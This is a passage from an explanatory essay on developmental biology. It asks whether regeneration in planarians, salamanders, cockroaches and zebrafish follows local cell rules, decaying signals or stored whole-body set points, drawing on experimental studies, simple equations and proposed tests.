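In worms with *notum* silenced, the old eyes did not grow back after removal, but when left in place they stayed and kept receiving new cells. No fixed layout that the worm restores by replacing missing parts and removing extra ones can explain this result. If the layout included the old eyes, they should have grown back, and if it didn't, the worm should have removed them or at least stopped supplying them with new cells. The three rules can explain the result, because starting an eye and maintaining one depend on different conditions.

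A defender of whole-body goals might answer that a goal can be limited in scope. A thermostat connected only to a heater will not cool a hot room, but it still controls the temperature when the room is cold. Planarians might likewise be able to replace missing eyes but not remove surplus ones. The extra eyes work and seldom arise in nature, so natural selection would do little to favour a way to remove them. A goal can also be imprecise. Many thermostats ignore a difference of a degree, and a worm might correct the general arrangement of its body while leaving an eye slightly out of place.

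This reply is reasonable, and it means that five-eyed worms do not refute every goal above the level of the cell. But they make the goal of having two eyes in the right places much less plausible. The remaining goal is closer to "start an eye in each target zone that lacks one", which the cells in and around that zone could do without any information about the rest of the worm. Anyone who proposes a limited goal also has to state its limits before the experiment. Otherwise, they can declare afterwards that any defect the worm fails to correct was outside the goal.

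The muscle coordinates are a better candidate for a whole-body set point than the number or position of the eyes. They begin to re-form after a cut even in worms with no neoblasts left, and they determine where new organs start. To test them separately from the anatomy, researchers could silence a position control gene just long enough for extra eyes to form, then let its activity recover. If the muscle pattern returned to normal and the extra eyes stayed, the worm would be correcting its coordinates but not its eyes. Researchers would still have to find out whether anything compares the muscle pattern with a set point or the pattern simply settles back into its usual form.

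## What makes regeneration stop at the right size and shape?

A planarian's eye keeps its size because cells join it and die at balanced rates. A salamander's new limb instead grows rapidly until it matches the rest of the body, then slows down. Levin often describes this as growth that continues until the limb is correct. This description fits what an observer sees but doesn't explain what makes the cells stop. *Enduring questions in regenerative biology and the search for answers* (Seifert, Duncan and Zayas, 2023) lists how regeneration ends among the field's unsolved problems.

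### Three rules for stopping

Growth could stop because a signal runs out. The injury would trigger enough growth signal to match the lost tissue, and the limb would grow until the signal was gone, much as an oven timer switches the oven off whether or not the food is cooked.

Another possibility is that cells grow until they match their neighbours. Suppose that cells along a limb carry marks of their position, numbered from 1 at the body to 9 at the tip, and that cells divide wherever the numbers skip. If a stump ending at 3 meets a tip at 9, new cells fill in 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8. Neighbouring numbers then differ by only one, so growth stops. The limb has the right length, although no cell has measured it. Biologists call this filling-in intercalation.

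The third rule is a comparison of the limb's overall length or shape with a set point.

All three rules produce a normal limb if nobody interferes, but they predict different results when an experimenter disturbs the growing part:

| Rule | Some of the new tissue dies | An experimenter grafts in surplus tissue |
|---|---|---|
| A signal runs down | The part ends up short, unless the damage renews the signal | The part ends up too long |
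| Neighbours match | Cells refill any gap in the sequence | Cells add still more tissue if the graft does not match its neighbours |
| The whole is compared with a set point | Growth continues until the part reaches its normal size | Growth stops early, or the part shrinks |

### Cockroach legs that grow too long

In the 1970s the German zoologist Horst Bohn cut and rejoined the legs of cockroaches, mainly at the tibia, a long segment of the lower leg. When he joined a stump cut near the top of the tibia to a piece cut near the bottom, the leg grew the missing middle. Any of the three rules could explain that.

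The opposite graft is more revealing. It joins a stump cut near the bottom of the tibia to a piece cut near the top, so the leg is too long from the start. In the numbering above, the stump might end at 7 and the graft run from 3 to 9:

$$1\;2\;3\;4\;5\;6\;7 \;\big|\; 3\;4\;5\;6\;7\;8\;9$$

This leg has 14 positions instead of nine. Cells at the join nevertheless fill in 6, 5 and 4:

$$1\;2\;3\;4\;5\;6\;7 \;\big|\; 6\;5\;4 \;\big|\; 3\;4\;5\;6\;7\;8\;9$$

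The leg is now 17 positions long, and the new section is back to front. In the real legs, its bristles pointed towards the body. In *Pattern Regulation in Epimorphic Fields* (1976), Vernon French, Peter Bryant and Susan Bryant based a general model on intercalation, covering salamander limbs and fly tissues as well as cockroach legs. They also numbered the positions around a limb like the hours on a clock, and proposed that cells fill a gap by the shorter route.

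If the leg compared its length with a set point, it should not have grown. Comparing its shape with a set point can't explain the result either, because no normal leg contains a reversed section. Nor can a signal triggered by the wound, since grafts that join matching levels create the same kind of wound but cause little extra growth. Matching between neighbouring cells predicts both when growth happens and the new section's orientation. This is a form of feedback, because growth removes the mismatch that drives it, but the mismatch is between adjacent cells.

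Explaining regrowth after a plain amputation requires one more assumption, because the stump has no tip to meet. Either the wound must first produce a new tip, or something else must make the cells grow outwards.

### Axolotl limbs

Salamander cells seem to carry marks of position too, since a limb regrows only what was cut off. Arce, Ceccarelli and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling proximalisation in axolotl limb regeneration*, analysed experiments with two proteins, Prod1 and Tig1, that are normally more abundant towards the shoulder. Cells at the tip of a blastema usually become part of the hand, but many of those that overproduced either protein ended up nearer the shoulder, although the limb grew at its usual rate. Individual cells therefore seem to carry their own marks, which they would need in order to match with their neighbours.

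Grafts support this rule only in part. If experimenters put a wrist blastema on an upper-arm stump, the graft makes a hand and the stump supplies the missing section, as in the cockroach. But a shoulder blastema on a wrist stump builds another whole arm instead of a reversed section, so the limb has two elbows. Salamander cells at a wound generally make only parts that lie further from the body than they do, which limits how they can fill a gap. The second elbow is even harder to explain if the animal compares the whole arm with a set point.

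Differences across the limb also matter, because regrowth starts when cells from the front and back edges meet at the wound, according to the Node's account of work by Otsuki and colleagues. *The cellular logic of limb regeneration* (Cherubino and McCusker, 2026) describes the whole process as communication between cells with different positional memories.

These marks can determine which parts form, but the parts must also be the right size. Axolotls keep growing throughout life, so their blastemas vary greatly in size. In *Allometry in limb regeneration and scale-invariant patterning*, Furukawa, Yamamoto and colleagues (2024) studied animals from 4 to 25 cm long. Blastema width scaled with stump width to the power 0.61, so a stump twice as wide had a blastema only about 1.5 times as wide.

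Cells towards the back edge of the blastema make a signalling protein called Shh, and cells towards the front edge make another, Fgf8. Each protein supports production of the other. Furukawa and colleagues divided the area covered by the two signals into a part where Shh dominates and a part where Fgf8 does. In blastemas from 0.5 to 3 mm wide, their fitted curves gave a nearly constant split of 47% to 53%. The first digit began about 60% of the way across this area, measured from the back. So the arrangement stays in proportion even though the area takes up less of a large blastema. This helps explain why large and small limbs have the same pattern, but not why they stop growing.

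Lyubaykina, Knapp and colleagues (2025), in *Static morphogen scaling enables proportional growth*, proposed an answer. In their model, tissue grows only where both signals are above a threshold. Growth pushes the two sources apart, the signals overlap less, and eventually growth stops. Suppose that both signals fade from a source concentration $C_0$ over a distance $L_0$, like the morphogen in a divided embryo. In the middle of a blastema of width $W$, the concentration of each is roughly $C_0\,e^{-W/2L_0}$. Growth stops when this reaches the threshold $T$, at a width of

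$$W = 2L_0 \ln\frac{C_0}{T}$$

If $L_0$ is 0.2 mm and the source concentration is 20 times the threshold, the blastema stops at about 1.2 mm.

A larger animal needs a wider blastema. Lyubaykina and colleagues found that, for this to happen, at least one property of the signals has to depend on the size of the animal and stay fixed while the blastema grows. If $L_0$ simply increased as the blastema grew, the overlap would never shrink and growth would never stop. Their measurements of axolotls 3, 5 and 7 cm long suggest that the size of the Fgf8 source is such a property. After they accounted for the size of the animal, the size of the blastema explained less than 0.1% of the remaining variation in the Fgf8 source, compared with 58% for the Shh source.

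In the model, the final width is exactly proportional to the animal's size only if signals also spread more easily in larger animals. But Furukawa and colleagues found that Shh reached about 0.17 mm beyond its source whatever the size of the blastema. That could be why the blastemas of large axolotls are relatively small.

This control can fail in the largest animals. *Adult regenerative defects arise from discordant scaling of signal dependent growth and patterning* (2026) reports that Shh signalling stops keeping up with body size in the largest adults. Their blastemas stop growing early, but the spacing between digits still increases with body size, so there is no room for the last digit. Extra Shh at the right time restores the digit. These limbs stopped growing before they were correct, although they could have made the missing digit if the signal had lasted. *The tiger salamander as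 a promising alternative model organism to the axolotl* also notes that adult axolotls often regrow abnormal limbs after severe bites.

The evidence on blastema growth therefore favours a signal that runs down. Unlike an oven timer, the signal depends on the width of the tissue, because growth weakens it. This is closer to a thermostat than the frog's BMP circuit is, because the feedback depends on size as well as the level of a molecule. But cells need only respond to the two concentrations around them, and the model includes no check on the number of digits.

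Surgery could test this. Removing a strip from the middle of a blastema that had just stopped growing would bring the sources closer together, and growth should resume. If a timer had stopped growth, removing the strip would not restart it. A cut that removed no tissue would show whether injury alone restarts growth. Inserting a strip into a growing blastema should stop it early, even with digits missing. If growth instead depended on a comparison with the finished limb, it should continue until the digits had formed.

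When the blastema phase ends, the new limb is still too small, especially in a large animal. Furukawa and colleagues' figures imply that a stump ten times as wide has an early limb only about 2.7 times as large. The limb then grows faster than an uninjured one until it catches up. Lyubaykina and colleagues report that this phase doesn't depend on Shh and Fgf8 and that nerves probably regulate it. Levin's description fits this phase best, since limbs with more to make up grow more. It is still unclear whether anything measures the shortfall. One test would be to transplant an undersized limb from a large axolotl to a small one. If the limb stopped growing at the size of the new host's limbs, the limit would come from the body, not the limb.

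### Zebrafish fins

A zebrafish's tail fin contains 16 to 18 bony rays, and each one regrows to its original length within about four weeks of being cut. A ray cut near its base grows faster than one cut near its tip, which makes up for much of the extra distance. Because the fin is forked, a straight cut removes more from the outer rays than from the middle ones. Researchers can therefore separate the effect of the cut's level from that of the length lost, and *Regrowth of zebrafish caudal fin regeneration is determined by the amputated length* (2020) concludes that the length lost determines regrowth.

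Rich, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Decaying and expanding Erk gradients process memory of skeletal size during zebrafish fin regeneration*, followed this growth in living fish. They measured Erk, an enzyme that promotes cell division, in the cells that form the bone of each ray. When they blocked its activation for a day, rays grew by an average of 7 micrometres instead of 131.

Average Erk activity fell almost in a straight line as the ray grew back. If $\varphi$ is the fraction of the lost length that has regrown, their measurements fit roughly

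$$E = 0.4\,(1-\varphi)$$

in the arbitrary units of their sensor. Activity was about 0.24 when 40% had regrown and 0.16 when 60% had. The relationship was the same whether a ray had lost 0.7 mm or 4 mm.

Rich and colleagues explain this without any comparison between current and target size, although a signal proportional to the fraction still missing looks like an error signal. In the first few days, skin cells at the tip of the stump make Fgf proteins, which activate Erk. The proteins last for days, and growth spreads them along the new ray while they slowly break down. Growth stops when too little Fgf is left. Similarly, if a car has just enough petrol for its journey, the level in the tank is proportional to the distance remaining, even though the tank does not measure distance.

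The starting amount must then match the loss. Rich and colleagues counted skin cells in which the gene for one of these proteins, *fgf20a*, was active. Three days after the cut, there was about one such cell for every micrometre of ray removed. They don't know how the stump produces the right number, but it may depend on cells carrying marks of their position. Autumn, Hu and colleagues found 489 genes whose activity during regrowth differed between the base and the tip of the fin. Lee and colleagues (2005), in *Fgf signaling instructs position-dependent growth rate during zebrafish fin regeneration*, showed that Fgf signalling isn't needed to maintain this positional information. According to *Dermoskeleton morphogenesis in zebrafish fins*, they blocked an Fgf receptor for 30 days, cut the fins and then lifted the block, and many of the fins regrew completely.

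### Fins that overgrow

Fish with the *longfin* mutation make too much of a potassium channel called Kcnh2a, and their fins grow too long both before and after amputation. Rich and colleagues suggest that a growth signal lasts longer in these fish, whereas a defender of set points could say that the channel changes the cells' voltage and thereby the target length. For each skin cell with active *fgf20a*, mutant rays grew about 1.5 micrometres and normal rays about 1. Erk activity also declined more slowly in the mutants, which suggested that the growth signal lasted about 6 days instead of 3.8. With these lifetimes, the researchers' model predicted the same 1.5-fold overgrowth.

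This favours the idea that growth stops because a signal runs down, but the test is not independent, because the lifetimes came from the decline of Erk itself. That decline might also be slow in a fin growing towards a longer set point. Measurements of how long the Fgf proteins last in each kind of fish would be better evidence.

The mutants also show that the starting amount can be wrong. In the outer rays of the lower half of the fin, the mutants had only 0.4 *fgf20a* cells per micrometre removed, and those rays regrew a smaller share of what they had lost than the middle rays.

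The tail fin may not represent every fin. In *Asymmetric regeneration dynamics in zebrafish pectoral fins*, Diegmiller, Bangru and colleagues (2026) found that the front and back of a regenerating pectoral fin keep growing differently, with corresponding differences in Erk activity and Wnt signalling.

### Catching up after a delay

A regenerating fin can catch up after its growth is slowed, which is evidence of feedback, because a fin growing on a fixed schedule would stay behind. Cudak, López-Delgado and colleagues (2024), in *Compartmentalization and synergy of osteoblasts drive bone formation in the regenerating fin*, used a drug to block Fgf signalling from the third to the fifth day after amputation, which left the new tissue shorter than normal. Two days after they stopped the drug, the fins had caught up. A region at the tip with active Wnt signalling had also grown larger than in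 untreated fins.

A signal that runs down might produce the same result, because some of it could remain unused during the block and drive growth afterwards. But Fgf protein has a lifetime of 3.8 days, so about 40% of the protein present at the start would break down in two days, and the fin should end up short unless cells made more. This estimate is uncertain because cells may break down Fgf partly by taking it in through the receptors that the drug blocks. Cudak and colleagues also measured the fins on day seven, long before they would have finished growing.

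Cudak and colleagues then killed bone-forming cells in the new tissue between days three and five. By day seven, the outer part of the regrowing bone had reached its normal length. The part nearer the body had not grown since the damage and was less than half as long as in untreated fins. The outer part did not grow enough extra tissue to make up the difference, so the whole ray was still short. This suggests that regions recover separately and counts against a rapid correction of total length, although two days may be too short to see a slow correction.

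A drug that blocked Fgf signalling did not affect recovery from this damage, but in Rich and colleagues' experiments, a different Fgf blocker stopped the rays from growing. Either the drugs differ in strength or damaged fins can use another growth signal, perhaps Wnt. The best current explanation for the tail fin is therefore a signal that declines from a starting amount matched to the amount of tissue lost, plus some feedback that the Erk model may not include.

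Researchers could distinguish between the rules by killing some of the *fgf20a* cells on day three, without shortening the ray, and following the fin until it stopped growing. If the initial signal determines the length, the ray should stay short. If the fin compares its length with a set point, the ray should grow more slowly or for longer but still reach its original length. Researchers could also kill part of the new ray after day ten, when *fgf20a* activity is almost back to normal, to test whether the fin can still correct a loss after the initial burst. They would have to check that the damage did not switch *fgf20a* back on.

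## Is the final form stored, or is it where the dynamics settle?

An animal may store its final form, or the form may recur because the dynamics of the system settle into it, like a ball in a bowl. Cells in the stump of a fin or limb seem to carry marks of their position, which could be evidence that the form is stored. But both explanations predict that a wounded animal will usually regrow its normal anatomy. To tell them apart, experimenters have to change what the animal will grow next time.

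### Attractors and set points

Suppose that $x$ is the amount of a protein in a cell, and that the protein promotes its own production:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -x + \frac{3x^2}{1+x^2}$$

The first term is breakdown and the second is production. They balance when $x = 0$ and when $x^2 - 3x + 1 = 0$, which gives $x \approx 0.382$ and $x \approx 2.618$. The states at 0 and 2.618 are attractors, because $x$ returns to them after a small disturbance. The value 0.382 is a threshold between them.

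If an experimenter adds 0.3 units to a cell that has none, breakdown (0.30) exceeds production (0.25) and the protein disappears. If the experimenter adds 0.5 units, production (0.60) exceeds breakdown (0.50), and the amount climbs to 2.618 and stays there. A single addition above the threshold permanently changes how much protein the cell holds, without changing the equation or the cell's DNA.

Now compare a controller with a separate set point, $r$:

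$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -k(x - r)$$

Here $k$ is the speed of correction. Pushing $x$ has no lasting effect, because $x$ always returns to $r$. But changing $r$ from 0 to 2.618 sends $x$ toward 2.618, even though $x$ is still 0 at the moment of the change.

In practice, experimenters can change where the system will end up without changing its present state by changing $r$. To do the same with the self-promoting protein, they would have to alter the constants in its equation, because the present amount of protein is the only trace of what happened before.

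A real animal could combine the two. Something physical has to hold the value of $r$, and a protein that promotes its own production would do this well. It is therefore useful to ask which variable lasts and what it controls. A lasting hidden variable is not necessarily a set point. If $r$ is a set point, $x$ should begin to move as soon as $r$ changes. If $x$ doesn't move until someone cuts the animal, either the injury switches correction on or the hidden variable only biases what happens at the wound.

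### Worms that regrow two heads

The best-known attempt to change what an animal will regrow used octanol, an alcohol that blocks gap junctions. Oviedo and colleagues reported in *Long-range neural and gap junction protein-mediated cues control polarity during planarian regeneration* (2010) that planarians treated with it could grow a head at both ends, and that the two-headed form returned in later rounds of regeneration without further treatment.

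Durant, Morokuma and colleagues studied the effect in more detail in *Long-Term, Stochastic Editing of Regenerative Anatomy via Targeting Endogenous Bioelectric Gradients* (2017). They cut the heads and tails off *Dugesia japonica* worms and, within 30 minutes, put the trunk pieces in octanol at 127 micromoles per litre. The paper gives the exposure as three days in its methods and 48 hours in its results. The pieces then regenerated in spring water until day 21. Of 593 pieces, 25% grew two heads, 72% looked normal and about 3% became eyeless and misshapen.

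All the worms came from one clone, and octanol leaves their tissues within a day. Silencing three genes for gap junction proteins also produces two-headed worms, so the effect probably comes from blocking the junctions. Octanol worked even after the rear of a piece had begun to form a tail. When Durant and colleagues waited two days before applying it, a tail gene's activity disappeared in three of ten pieces and weakened in three others.

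They then cut the worms again:

| Worms | Treatment after the new cut | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two-headed | Water | All 100 grew two heads |
| Normal-looking, previously treated | Water | 23% of 155 grew two heads |
| Normal-looking, previously treated | Octanol again | 24.5% of 439 grew two heads |
| Two-headed | SCH-28080, a drug that blocks an ion pump | 34% of 102 grew one head |
| Normal-looking, previously treated | SCH-28080 | 1% of 100 grew two heads |

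Two-headed worms may regrow both heads without any separate memory of that form. Removing both heads leaves a trunk that grew between them, and its tissue probably points outwards from the middle in both directions. Muscle cells switch on *notum* at a wound that faces the old head. Both wounds in this trunk face an old head, so the same local rule would produce two heads. Octanol would then have pushed the present state past a threshold, as the added protein does in the first equation.

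Durant and colleagues report that the two-headed form also returned after worms tore themselves in two, which may be harder to explain with the local rule. If the tear ran through the middle, each half would have one head and a wound facing away from it, where the local rule predicts a tail. Researchers could test this by cutting two-headed worms exactly across the middle. A head at the new wound would count against the rule, and a tail would support it.

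### The worms that looked normal

Durant and colleagues took octanol-treated worms that looked normal and cut them again in plain water, up to eight weeks after the original operation. Nearly a quarter grew two heads, which the team says untreated pieces of this size never do. Until then, the researchers had assumed that octanol had failed to affect these worms, which they call cryptic.

The cryptic worms had no hidden second head. Three genes that mark mature head tissue were active only at the front, as was *ndk*, an early gene that helps determine where the brain forms. In the tail, the activity of a gene for a Wnt receptor and the density of dividing neoblasts did not differ significantly from those in untreated worms. The treatment had changed what the worms might grow next without changing their visible anatomy or these markers. This makes the cryptic worms much better evidence of a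 separate memory than the two-headed ones.

It is less clear that cryptic worms store a body plan. In Tufts University's *Researchers reveal bioelectric patterns guiding worms' regenerative body plan after injury* (2017), Fallon Durant describes the altered plan as stored in the bioelectric networks of these seemingly normal worms. *Bioelectric networks* describes a circuit that normally specifies one head but can be reset to "2" by experimenters. But a cryptic worm set to 2 should grow two heads after every cut, and about three quarters of these worms grow only one.

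In each of several rounds of cutting, about a quarter of the cryptic worms that still had one head grew two. The worms therefore can't be a mixture in which a quarter are set to grow two heads and the rest one, because all those set to grow two would have done so after the first round, and the others would have grown one head from then on. Two pieces of the same treated fragment could also turn out differently. The most natural reading is that every cryptic worm has the same defect, a rear wound that no longer reliably becomes a tail.

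The intact worms also kept their tails for weeks, even though planarians constantly replace their cells. If octanol had changed a set point and the worms were always correcting their form toward it, a second head should have started to grow without a cut.

### Voltage as a memory

Durant and colleagues looked for the hidden change by examining the voltage across cell membranes. The inside of a cell is normally negative compared with the outside. Biologists call a cell depolarised when this difference is smaller and hyperpolarised when it is larger. Using a dye that glows more brightly in depolarised cells, the researchers found that an ordinary worm's head is depolarised compared with its tail. In cryptic worms that later grew two heads, the tail region was depolarised too.

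The dye reaches only about the outer 0.05 mm of the worm. A more serious limitation is that the analysis focused on cryptic worms that went on to grow two heads. If chance determines the outcome after each cut, cryptic worms that will regrow one head should have depolarised tails too. If their tails are normal, something determined the outcome before the cut, and the voltage might predict it.

The drug SCH-28080 provides more direct evidence. It blocks a pump that exchanges hydrogen ions for potassium ions, and it hyperpolarises planarian tissue. About a third of the treated two-headed worms regrew one head and kept doing so through at least four more rounds of cutting. So the drug can prevent a head from forming, but the restored worms may keep their form simply because they have a normal head end and tail end again. The results in cryptic worms are more informative, because nearly all regrew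 one head after treatment and their stable state was that of ordinary worms. The drug therefore seems to have erased the hidden change as well as suppressing a head. But it also changes the movement of hydrogen ions, so voltage may not be the only cause.

Physiologists usually expect cells to return quickly to their normal voltage, but *Bioelectric memory*, a 2015 modelling study, found that a cell with a suitable mix of ion channels can settle at either of two voltages. In *Bistability of Somatic Pattern Memories*, Pezzulo, LaPalme and colleagues (2019) tested how long an altered voltage lasts in intact planarians. They soaked the worms for three days in nigericin, a chemical that carries potassium ions across membranes, with extra potassium in the water. The worms were still depolarised one week and three weeks after the team removed the chemical.

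Pezzulo and colleagues add that the change grew stronger over those weeks, as some memories do in the brain, but the difference between the two time points was not significant. The experiment supports a lasting change in voltage but does not connect it to the number of heads, because the team measured voltage in intact worms and did not measure what the worms grew after a cut.

### One circuit with two outcomes

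Pezzulo and colleagues compare a cryptic worm to someone looking at a drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit, but never as a blend of the two. They propose that the worm's tissue holds two latent pattern memories, one for a single head and one for two heads, and that an injury brings out one of them at random. They also draw a comparison with the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation. When experimenters suddenly changed the cues around a rat, its hippocampal activity flickered between the patterns for the old and new surroundings before settling on the new one.

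These analogies do not identify which ion channels make up the worm's circuit, but the equation for the self-promoting protein shows how such a circuit could work. Let $x$ be the strength of a head-forming signal at the rear wound, with a starting value that varies randomly between pieces with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the average is 0.05, fewer than one piece in 2,000 starts above the threshold of 0.382 and grows a second head. If the average rises to 0.315, about 25% do, but each piece still settles firmly into one state or the other.

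The numbers are only an illustration, but they show that the tissue doesn't need a memory of the two-headed form, only a lasting change that brings the starting value closer to the threshold. The equation alone cannot supply that change, because it has only two attractors and there are three lasting kinds of worm (ordinary, cryptic and two-headed). The real system must have a third attractor or another variable, such as the voltage of the tail, that affects where $x$ starts.

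In Durant and colleagues' model, a signal in an ordinary worm travels from front to back through gap junctions and ensures that regeneration produces the normal form. A depolarised tail interrupts this signal, and the pathways for making a head and for making a tail then compete. This could explain why a second dose of octanol did not increase the proportion of two-headed worms, since the signal was already gone.

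The model is less convincing about the front of the worm. In the model, the two pathways compete at both wounds when someone cuts a cryptic worm again. If each wound independently had an even chance of becoming a head, a quarter of the pieces would have two heads, half would have one and a quarter would have none. All 155 recut worms had one or two heads. Either the odds of forming a head differ between the ends, or what happens at one wound affects the other.

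### Could Wnt signalling explain the cryptic worms?

The hidden variable might be chemical. Because Wnt signalling sustains itself, a slightly weakened gradient might maintain an existing tail but sometimes fail to start a new one.

Durant and colleagues object that existing Wnt models can't explain why the two-headed form lasts, why identical treatment has different results, or why changing the voltage reverses the effect. The first two are weak objections to Wnt in general, because positive feedback can preserve a change and small random differences can matter near a threshold. Normal gene activity in cryptic tails doesn't rule out a weakened beta-catenin gradient either, because that gradient doesn't appear in RNA. Measuring the protein in slices of cryptic worms would be a good test of whether the gradient is weakened.

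The effect of voltage is harder to explain by Wnt signalling alone. Silencing the beta-catenin gene normally produces extra heads, but earlier work from Levin's laboratory found that SCH-28080 can suppress them. The drug therefore seems to act after beta-catenin or through a separate route. *Physiological controls of large-scale patterning in planarian regeneration* reports that a drug that opens chloride channels can also produce two-headed worms if the surrounding solution makes it depolarise the cells. Voltage and Wnt signalling may well affect each other, in which case neither has to be the sole memory.

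Another possibility is that the piece retains a direction. *Neural control of body-plan axis in regenerating planaria* (Pietak, Bischof and colleagues, 2019) models worms in which cells transport morphogens one way along the body, probably along nerve fibres, instead of relying on diffusion alone. The model predicts what fraction of pieces will regenerate abnormally, and the team confirmed its predictions for some new cuts. In a two-headed worm, nerves that had reorganised around both heads could preserve the altered axis. The model could explain a cryptic worm only if something disturbed transport but left the anatomy intact.

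Older experiments also suggest that electricity can affect the axis. Marsh and Beams reset the polarity of regenerating flatworms with an external electric field, as Durant, Bischof and colleagues recount in *The Role of Early Bioelectric Signals* (2019). But not every bioelectric change lasts. In related experiments, flatworms grew heads shaped like those of other species, but the heads returned to normal within weeks, according to Popular Science's *Scientists Have Made Worms With Heads Resembling Other Species*.

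### Have other researchers repeated the result?

*Two-headed planaria*, a single-author preprint, reports replicating the two-headed worms with gap junction blockers. In *The Gap Junction Blocker Octanol Induces Bipolar Head Regeneration*, Collins, Garcia and O'Gara (2012) treated *Lumbriculus*, a segmented worm only distantly related to planarians, with octanol. Most of the worms regrew normally, but some grew a head in the wrong place.

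Neither result confirms the hidden change in cryptic worms, and that change matters more for the argument about memory. The evidence described here for it comes from Levin's laboratory. A replication would not need to be large. If a quarter of cryptic worms really grow two heads after another cut, the chance that 20 in a row would all grow one head is only 0.3%. The replication would also need untreated worms cut to the same size, because very thin pieces sometimes grow two heads without treatment.

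### A fin shape set before the fin exists

A zebrafish's tail fin is forked because its central rays are only about 65% as long as its longest outer rays. Surette, Donahue and colleagues (2025), in *Caudal fin shape imprinted during late zebrafish embryogenesis*, changed this shape with a brief pulse of Shh, the signalling protein that helps a salamander's limb regrow. They used fish with an added, heat-activated Shh gene and warmed the embryos for 15 minutes two days after fertilisation. Shh gene activity rose 5- to 20-fold and returned to normal within a day.

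The fish grew up with nearly triangular fins. Their central rays were about 30% longer than usual, while their longest rays were the normal length. The pulse also worked on the third day after fertilisation, but not on the fourth or fifth. Warming only the tail end of the embryo was enough. A drug that blocked the Shh pathway after the pulse partly restored the fork.

The first fin rays do not appear until about day nine, so for roughly a week the embryos carried the change without any rays whose lengths could preserve it. The extra cell division in the centre of the fin appeared only about ten days after the pulse. The activity of several *hox13* genes did change early, spreading across wider, more overlapping regions. These genes help to give tissue at the rear of the body its regional identity. Surette and colleagues suspect that their wider activity altered the fin, but they have not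 shown that these genes hold the memory in an adult.

When the researchers cut off the triangular fins, the fins grew back triangular within 30 days. This result alone has the same weakness as the evidence from two-headed worms, because the stump belonged to a triangular fin and its cells could carry the corresponding marks. Other fin experiments separate present anatomy from memory more clearly. Interfering with thyroid hormone or with calcineurin, an enzyme that affects growth, can make a fin regenerate with the wrong length or pattern of rays. When that fin is cut again without the treatment, it grows back normal, so the abnormal fin can't have been the record that guided its replacement.

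That record probably doesn't specify the shape of the whole fin. Surette and colleagues gave the Shh pulse to mutants with long fins, mutants with short fins and fish without normal thyroid hormone. All three groups developed triangular fins, so overall fin length and the relative lengths of the rays have at least partly separate controls. The central rays of the altered fish grew about 35% faster than usual. If cells in each region retain their own tendency to grow faster or slower, a triangular fin would form without any comparison with a finished shape.

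### How axolotl cells keep their place

Researchers know more about the molecules that preserve position in an axolotl's limb. Otsuki, Plattner and colleagues (2025), in *Molecular basis of positional memory in limb regeneration*, found that cells towards the back edge, on the side of the little finger, keep *Hand2*, a gene that encodes a transcription factor, weakly active throughout life. After amputation, *Hand2* activity rises, and some of the cells begin to make Shh, which increases *Hand2* activity in the cells that receive it. When the limb has regrown, Shh production stops and *Hand2* activity returns to its earlier low level.

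The memory does not depend on the descendants of the cells that made Shh in the embryo. When Otsuki and colleagues removed nearly 90% of these descendants, the limb still produced Shh and regrew at about the normal time. Skin from the back edge of a limb can make an extra limb grow when researchers graft it to a wound on the front edge, and *Hand2* is important for this effect. Normal skin produced an extra limb in three of six grafts, and skin with mutated *Hand2* in none of six.

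The team then moved cells from the front edge to the back, where they kept their front identity for two weeks. After an amputation, the moved cells that entered the blastema switched on *Hand2*, while those that stayed in the stump did not. Some of the converted cells made Shh after a second amputation, so they had kept their new identity through a full round of regrowth. Cells moved from back to front did not convert, and all three limbs that received them regrew with an abnormal pattern.

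A drug that blocked Shh signalling prevented the front cells from converting. Another drug, which activated the pathway, could convert front cells in a blastema without moving them, and the change lasted through another amputation, but it did not convert cells in the animal's uncut limb. The activating drug's effect is similar to that of the brief push in the equation for the self-promoting protein, except that cells can respond to the drug only during regeneration and cross the threshold much more easily in one direction than the other.

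The loop between *Hand2* and Shh is only part of the memory. It can't keep *Hand2* active between injuries, because intact limbs don't make Shh. Some other mechanism must do this, perhaps involving how the cell packages its DNA. Otsuki and colleagues also don't yet know what stops the back identity from spreading further each time the limb regrows.

*Hand2* also doesn't specify the form of a limb. When the researchers made it strongly active in connective tissue across the whole developing limb, the animals grew only a short spike or no limb, presumably because the limb's two edges no longer differed. Grafted cells also keep the marks of their position between shoulder and hand. According to *Limb blastema formation*, blastemas from the wrist, elbow and upper arm transplanted to the hind limb produced the corresponding parts, starting at the ankle, knee and thigh. Retinoic acid, a chemical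 related to vitamin A, can shift these marks towards the body. Along a third direction, differences between the upper and lower sides of the limb are needed to start Shh production, according to research discussed in the commentary by Cherubino and McCusker.

### A whole form, one axis or a local position?

These experiments support several kinds of memory, but they vary in how much the memory has to contain:

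| Case | What lasts | What it seems to specify |
|---|---|---|
| Two-headed worms | Probably trunk tissue that points outwards at both ends | The direction of the head-to-tail axis |
| Cryptic worms | A depolarised tail or another hidden change | The chance that the rear wound becomes a head |
| Triangular zebrafish fins | Unknown, possibly a change in *hox13* activity | The relative growth of central and outer rays |
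| Axolotl limbs | Low *Hand2* activity | A cell's position towards the back edge of the limb |

Deer antlers may be another case of local memory. Levin describes antler injuries that led to an extra branch at the same place in later years, after the injured antler had fallen off. A record of the injury must have survived outside the antler, probably in the scalp, but it would only have to specify where the extra branch goes.

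Octanol can give a flatworm a second head by causing a change at one end of the axis, because planarian cells can already build a head wherever the right local conditions arise. The second head therefore doesn't require a stored whole form, although its correctly arranged brain and eyes make it look like a better candidate for one. The cryptic worms show that the change caused by octanol can stay hidden, and the fin experiments show that a memory can survive while the anatomy is wrong. Neither result establishes that cells compare the whole body with a stored plan.

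A graft could test whether two-headed worms have a set point of two heads. Researchers would attach a third head to the side of a two-headed worm, far from either end, then cut off the two original heads. If the tissue compares the number of heads with a set point of two, only one should grow back. If each wound follows its own local state, both should grow back, leaving the worm with three.

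## Can separated cells reassemble into a whole animal?

A limb stump or trunk fragment keeps its tissue arrangement, which could guide what grows next. Separating the cells destroys that arrangement. If the mixed cells still form a normal animal, the old body's layout can't have guided them, although each cell may still retain some trace of where it came from.

### Sponges pressed through cloth

Sponges have no nerves, muscles or gut. They feed by pumping water through canals and small chambers, where collar cells beat their whip-like flagella. In 1907 the American zoologist H. V. Wilson cut up a red sponge, *Microciona prolifera*, wrapped the pieces in fine cloth and squeezed the bag under sea water, releasing red clouds of separate cells.

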